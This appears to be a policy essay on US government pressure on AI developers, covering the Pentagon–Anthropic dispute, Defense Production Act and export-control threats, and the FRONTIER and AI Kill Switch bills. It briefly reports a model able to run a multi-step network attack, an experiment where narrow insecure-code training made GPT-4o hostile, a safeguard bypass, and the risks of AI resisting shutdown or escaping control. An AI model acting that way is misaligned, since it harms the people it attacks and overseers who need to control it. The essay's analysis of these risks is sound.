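A government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. In 2020 Britain ordered its telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks, but gave them until the end of 2027 because the networks depended on it. The Pentagon's six-month transition could have had a similar explanation. Lin treated the DPA threat as evidence that officials did not believe their own warnings, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it", but officials could have thought it was both.

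Officials could consistently call Anthropic both essential and a danger if they feared that Claude would refuse a lawful task at a bad moment. They could then look for a way to remove the refusals. But if they feared that Anthropic would secretly poison its next model, a DPA order would be reckless, because it would force a suspected saboteur to build software for the armed forces.

The government's later conduct fits a fear of refusals much better than a fear of sabotage. Officials who expected sabotage would hardly have tried to close a new contract the day after the designation, or discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, as the White House did in April. According to news reports that month, the NSA was already using the model.

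The Pentagon's more believable reason was its fear of refusals, but section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Section 4713 is worded more broadly and suited the Pentagon's case better, though it too was written about people who tamper with technology. The D.C. Circuit read it to cover a supplier that states its limits openly, and that reading would let officials apply it to many ordinary contract disputes.

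### Export controls and the Nvidia report

In October 2026 Emil Michael, who also sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force, vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies had reason to take this seriously, because a licence requirement had led Anthropic to switch off two models in June.

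The dispute is over whether officials can lawfully use export controls to pressure developers, since the controls exist to keep technology from foreigners who might misuse it. When a developer refuses to let officials test a model before its release, they know less about what foreign hackers could do with it, so a licence requirement has some connection to the refusal. The requirement has no such connection to a developer's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms. Michael could reply that the Export Control Reform Act gives officials wide discretion over new technologies, though lawyers doubt that it covers remote use of a model.

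The Commerce Department issues these licences, so Michael could not carry out the threat. He might still lose a free speech case, as the Rhode Island commission did even though it could not prosecute anyone. But a company would have to show that he was trying to suppress or punish speech, and a general demand for cooperation does not show that.

The other episode concerns Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost and then regained his position as its chief executive. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the DPA to pressure Nvidia's board to bring him back. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays the report and a Pentagon official's statement that "no such proposal was made" by the secretary, his deputy or the under secretary.

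Whether the discussions took place is therefore disputed, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened the board. The New York Times, however, reported that Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped assure Nvidia's directors that the administration did not consider him a security threat.

The DPA does not let the president choose a company's chief executive. But an unnamed administration official told the Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia switch production to less profitable military work. The government could therefore have used the threat of a lawful kind of order to control Nvidia's choice of chief executive. Nvidia could have challenged such an order by arguing that its real purpose had nothing to do with national defence, though judges seldom question the government's claim that an order serves that purpose. It would have had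 no order to challenge if its board had given in to a private threat.

### What a court can do about a threat

Courts can help a company most when it has refused a government demand and been punished for it. Judge Lin could set aside the section 3252 designation and stop agencies from carrying out the president's ban because both had left a public record. Anthropic also had written insults from officials as evidence, and enough money to sue in two courts at once. A more careful official would leave less evidence by making the threat by telephone and giving a technical reason for the penalty.

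Even a clear win in court cannot restore Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. No judge ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude, and by September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Contractors may also choose to stop using them. Section 4713 bars contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work but not on other work. After the September ruling, however, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Keeping separate tools for Pentagon work and other work may cost a contractor more than giving up Claude.

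Compensation is unlikely too. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages over retaliation for their speech. State officials are easier to sue, but in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. So an official who expects to lose in court may still think a threat is worth making.

A company that gives in will rarely sue, because it would be attacking an agreement it had signed with a customer or regulator it still needs. Other people, such as users who lose a feature, might sue, but under *Murthy* they must show that the pressure caused their loss. They can succeed if the threat is in writing. In 2015 a sheriff in Illinois wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried adult advertisements, and both did within days. An appeals court ordered him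 to stop the threats and to send the card companies a copy of its order, but it could not make them serve Backpage again.

If a company sues before it has given in or been penalised, a judge may conclude that a warning in a meeting is not yet a final decision and that the official may never act on it. Suing early is easier under free speech law, because the threat itself can silence people. But a developer under pressure to change a contract or replace an executive would usually have to wait for the government to act before suing. Lin's first ruling came a month after Hegseth's deadline.

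## Should these powers reach AI labs and platforms?

The government never issued an order to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, but it punished the company for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Exempting AI companies from mobilisation laws would therefore not protect them from government pressure. A clear statute might protect them better, because it could set conditions officials must meet before acting.

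The answer also depends on what officials would demand. An order for time on a developer's servers is far milder than an order to train a model that selects targets, and an argument for the first may not justify the second. Rozenshtein likewise stressed that the threat against Anthropic went much further than the reporting duty President Biden imposed.

### The case for compulsion

Pentagon officials start from the state's duty to defend the country, which hardly anyone in the dispute denies. Amodei accepted in February that military decisions belong to the government. The duty is a moral claim, so it doesn't depend on any prediction about AI. But it doesn't by itself justify compulsion, because governments mostly equip their armies by buying from willing sellers. Supporters of compulsion can reply that a country needs a fallback for when buying fails. The United States still registers young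 men for a possible military draft, although it last drafted anyone in the early 1970s. If the state may conscript a person in an emergency, it is hard to see why a company's servers should be exempt.

The next premise is that a few private firms hold decisive capabilities. There is good evidence that the leading firms are few. The Center for American Progress counts three American developers with a clear lead: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There is also evidence that the capabilities are serious. Ball and Frazier describe a British government test in which Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. Any claim that such an ability would decide a war is a forecast. OpenAI soon had a model with similar hacking skills, so Anthropic was not the only supplier for long.

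Grogan (2026) raises a different objection in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that models with freely downloadable weights have caught up with closed ones, and that a government with its own copy no longer depends on any company's policies. The second point is sound, but the first is out of date. Grogan thought that ever-larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and progress since March has proved him wrong. The best open models are still some months behind. A model that is a few months old may be good enough for sorting satellite images. The premise that a government needs the latest model is more convincing for hacking, where an attacker with the better model can find flaws that the defender has missed.

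Supporters also argue that voluntary supply can fail in a crisis. In February 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused, but the Pentagon quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI instead. Ball and Frazier expect companies to volunteer for government testing too. A defender of compulsion would answer that these incentives apply in peacetime. In a long war, every leading developer might refuse the same task, or all of them might have promised their computing capacity to other customers. Neither has happened, so this argument rests mostly on a forecast. The evidence for voluntary cooperation is also limited, because the other companies knew what had happened to Anthropic and may have cooperated partly to avoid the same treatment.

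Security against theft is a stronger example of something the market may fail to supply. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government must treat the security of these laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A company has good reason to accept help in protecting its most valuable asset. The government would need to compel it only if the protection was so expensive, or slowed research so much, that the company preferred to risk theft.

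The argument the Pentagon pressed hardest in February was that elected officials, not executives, should decide how the military uses a technology. Some people outside the Pentagon also distrust executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, though he was writing about the speed of AI development, not weapons.

This premise supports civilian control of the armed forces, which Anthropic did not threaten. Anthropic gave no soldier an order, and its refusal left Hegseth free to use another model. The right to decide what an army does with its equipment is different from the right to decide what a citizen must build for it. The Pentagon's best reply is that if all the leading developers adopted the same limit, their contracts would work like a law that no voter had approved. That would be a problem for democracy,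 but Congress could solve it by writing rules on autonomous weapons that bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. Congress also has a better claim than an appointed secretary to speak for the voters.

### The case against compulsion

Opponents' first concern is political abuse. Senator Warren said that Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government. She and Senator Kim still want a strong DPA. The Center for American Progress is more worried about what an administration could do in secret. It imagines officials dictating what a model may say as a condition of its release, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested.

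These examples are hypothetical, but a federal judge found in August that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court that upheld one of the two designations in September saw the motive differently. Even if the judge was right, the officials used procurement law and social media posts, so a ban on using the DPA against AI companies would have prevented none of it. The Center for American Progress sensibly concludes that its proposed safeguards should cover any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the administration cites.

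A second argument is that compulsion deters investors, researchers and foreign customers. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argues that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government is willing to do to force changes in their products. She also expects foreign governments to use the same tactic to make their own demands.

The evidence so far suggests that the ultimatum did not deter investment. On 19 November, nine months after it was issued, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. That does not refute Huddleston, because the government never carried out the DPA threat, and investors might take a completed seizure or a forced retraining much more seriously. Foreign governments hardly needed the American example, since Britain had served its secret notice on Apple more than a year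 before the ultimatum. The effect on companies' openness is more plausible. Ball and Frazier warn that laboratories will stop sharing information if they conclude that "cooperation invites leakage", and a company that expects an order has a similar reason to conceal its most useful capabilities.

Firms and their staff may also refuse on grounds of conscience. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. American law gives such objections little weight. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a conscientious objector must oppose all war, not only a particular one. Anthropic sells to the armed forces and objects to two uses, so it could not meet that test even if companies could qualify as conscientious objectors.

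A researcher can still resign, however, because the DPA's priority power does not cover employment contracts. The argument therefore matters in practice even to people who find it morally weak. Researchers may be harder to replace than drafted soldiers, since there may be only a few people who know how to retrain a particular model. Any estimate of how many would leave is a guess.

Forced removal of safeguards might also make a model less reliable. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan argued this about Claude in February's dispute, and there is some experimental support for it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time when asked a set of questions unrelated to code, so a narrow change in training can have wide effects. But teaching a model to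 do something harmful is different from teaching it to refuse less, and Anthropic was itself willing to sell a version of Claude with fewer refusals. The danger is greater if outsiders do the work in a hurry, without the developer's tests.

### Proposals for a national AI project

The last argument against compulsion is that it could concentrate too much power in the state. This concern applies to proposals to bring frontier AI under direct government control, but not to a priority order, since the company keeps its business and fills one more order.

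In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Supporters of such a project want to beat China and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government might use the DPA to centralise AI development without nationalisation. If it used its allocation power to claim most of the country's AI chips, private companies could no longer train frontier models. She notes that lawyers disagree about whether this would be feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

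Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but she proposes safeguards in case it does. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of each new model. Engineers as well as managers could trigger an emergency pause, and work could continue only after the team had made a positive case that the next stage was safe. Staff who disagreed would have a formal process for resolving their objections, and a representative would protect their anonymity.

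*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) opposes a national project and favours an internationally agreed halt to development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. They accept that a single project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models, so they rate its risk of misuse as low. But they rate three other risks as high: losing control of the AI, war with a rival that fears being left behind, and a harmful political order that becomes permanent. If development is left to companies, they rate the risks of war and a permanent harmful order as lower than under a national project, and the risk of misuse as higher.

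These ratings are judgements about something no country has tried. The argument about power needs fewer assumptions. A government that ran the best models and controlled the largest platforms could monitor its critics, answer them at scale and reduce the number of people who saw their posts. Private owners have already combined the two, as SpaceX has with its chatbot and the platform X, and defenders of state control can point out that nobody elected them. But users and advertisers can leave X, and a government can regulate it. If the government ran the combined business, it would be both owner and regulator.

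### Platforms and unpublished research

The argument for elected control is a reason not to give the government these powers over platforms. Voters can hold a defence secretary to account only if they can learn what the armed forces are doing and argue about it, and much of that argument now happens on platforms. Letting an official remove criticism of a war weakens the accountability that was supposed to justify his control over that war.

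The argument from scarcity is also weaker for platforms, because a ministry can already warn people of an attack without their help. It may need their help to counter forged evacuation notices, which could get people killed, and that supports a temporary duty to display an official correction. The case for removing other wartime falsehoods depends on predicting how much they change people's behaviour. Officials have a better case when a hostile state controls a platform's data, because the threat then doesn't depend on anyone's opinions.

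The case for forcing companies to disclose unpublished research depends on whether officials want a warning or want the technology for themselves. Companies have sometimes given warnings without being ordered to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings in December. If they stay silent, requiring them to disclose test results is easier to defend than requiring them to disclose training methods, because test results are usually enough for a warning. A single spy could steal the unpublished methods of every leading laboratory if one agency held them all.

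An order not to publish a method keeps it from rivals, but also from people who could use it for defence or find its mistakes. The government therefore needs evidence of a specific danger before issuing such an order.

### The power to stop a model

Amodei refuses to let the Pentagon decide what his company must supply, but he wants the government to be able to stop what the company is building. In a June essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed in November that the government also be able to block risky training. Developers would have to accept outside testing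 and wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this "speed limit" to itself.

In September, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Karpf had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares. A rule can still be good if a company would benefit from it, though that benefit is a good reason for somebody else to write the rule.

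Amodei's two positions differ in principle. Safety regulators can stop a company from selling a dangerous car but cannot make it build a tank. In practice, though, officials can use the power to stop a product to win other concessions. While Anthropic waited for the Commerce Department to lift the export controls on its models in June, it promised the government earlier access to future ones. A law that lets officials stop a model must therefore specify the conditions for lifting the ban, or officials can use the ban to extract promises.

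Two bills before Congress would create such a power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the bill lists, such as by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

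The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after certain incidents, such as a system resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths through unintended behaviour. The bill has one sponsor from each party (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

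| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| **Time limit on orders** | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| **Company's first appeal** | Hearing at the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days | Request to the secretary within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days |
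| **Court review** | Only after a final order, apart from some constitutional claims | On a petition filed within 60 days |
| **Report to Congress** | Within 3 days | Required, with no deadline |
| **Compensation** | None | None |
| **Maximum civil penalty for defying an order** | $10 million a day for each violation | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would have improved the June directive by requiring the commerce secretary to describe the dangerous practice "with reasonable particularity", show Anthropic the information behind the order, and state the conditions for lifting it. Once Anthropic had met those conditions, he would have had to lift the order.

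The bill gives much less help in court, because a judge could not normally review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before any judge could consider whether the evidence justified them. An official could avoid ordinary court review altogether by imposing a ban of up to 45 days and letting it lapse, but could not repeat the ban without materially different facts.

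The clause that makes the bill the only route for such restrictions has another gap. It binds even the president, but it covers only actions officials take because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June directive reportedly cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would exploit the models. The Commerce Department could give the same reason again and argue that its ordinary export powers still applied.

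The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied in June. Amazon's researchers had found a way round a safeguard, but the model had not caused a disaster or resisted its operators. Requiring an incident first keeps officials from acting on speculation, but it also stops them from acting in time. The bill would also give the job to the civilian cybersecurity agency, which is short of staff.

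A broader measure, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a June 2026 discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers safety reports, outside audits, jobs, education and cybersecurity, but lists no emergency power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years.

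The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill adds the emergency power and continuous assessment of the largest developers by licensed outside bodies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), such a body would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers, an omission that the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises. The omission is serious because an employee may be the first to know that a company has hidden a danger or that an official has made an improper demand.

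Both bills reached the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the other bill as also in committee. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing AI systems. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, links his request to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither bill has become law, and both will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

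### Seven limits on a wartime order

Neither bill nor the June draft would restrict an order to supply or change a model. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the military's use of a model would not normally count as one.

Suppose the United States is at war and the Pentagon orders Anthropic to supply Claude for selecting targets without human approval. The Pentagon also demands the training method behind Claude's refusals, so that a contractor can remove the refusals. The order names no operation and has no end date. Even if a court accepted the Defense Production Act as authority for all of this, which is a generous assumption, Congress could still limit the power, and each limit would change the order differently.

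A last-resort rule would require officials to show that no willing supplier could provide what they needed. They would first have to ask OpenAI, Google and the makers of specialised targeting software. This rule would probably have ended the February dispute, since another developer was ready to sign. In a war, a search that took months could lead to deaths, so the law should let officials stop looking after a few days or reject an alternative that performs much worse. The Commerce Department's allocation policy already contains a milder version of this rule.

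A narrow-purpose limit would require the Pentagon to name a programme in its order, such as defending two air bases against drones that arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. It could not then use the same order to choose targets in a city. This would remove much, though perhaps not all, of the moral objection. The limit would be difficult to enforce because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network. An independent inspector with a security clearance would have to check.

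If Congress borrowed the FRONTIER Act's period for final orders, this order would expire after 90 days unless officials made a new finding based on current facts. Expiry works well for server access, which Anthropic can switch off, but badly for a training method, which the contractor's engineers would still know after the order ended. Renewals can also become routine, as they have for dozens of declared emergencies, and the FRONTIER Act does not limit their number.

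**Compensation.** The Pentagon would pay the normal price for Claude, as it does under the DPA now. A fair law would also pay for the extra engineering and promise to cover claims if the system killed the wrong people. The two bills' lack of compensation is easier to defend, since governments do not usually pay a manufacturer when they take a dangerous product off the market. A company forced to build something for the state has a much stronger claim to compensation.

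Under both bills, a company would normally have to obey an order while it appealed. This is reasonable for an order to stop a dangerous model, because a few days' delay could be disastrous. But a judge should review the demand for the training method before the company hands it over, perhaps within a week, because winning a later appeal could not make the method secret again. Anthropic could start supplying the ordinary model in the meantime, so the air bases would not have to wait for the ruling.

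**Reports to Congress.** The relevant committees would receive the order within three days, with any secret details in a classified annex. Members would learn that the Pentagon wanted to remove human approval from some attacks, and many might think Congress should decide that. A report alone would not stop the order, and the president could veto a resolution to block it. Congress could avoid the veto by writing into law beforehand that an order lapses after a fixed time unless both houses approve it, as Britain does with emergency regulations.

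**Secure handling of research.** The FRONTIER Act lets a developer require outside auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything. The bill also limits access to safety reports to officials with a specific need to know. Similar rules for this order would let a few named officials study the method at Anthropic's offices but keep it from a contractor that might compete with the company. Anthropic's own staff would then have to do the retraining, and some of them might resign.

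Even with all seven limits in force, the Pentagon could still require Anthropic to supply Claude for the two air bases for 90 days if no other supplier could do the job. It would probably not get the training method. The Pentagon would also need to test whether the retrained model could tell enemy drones from friendly ones. None of the seven limits requires that test, so Congress would have to add it as an eighth.
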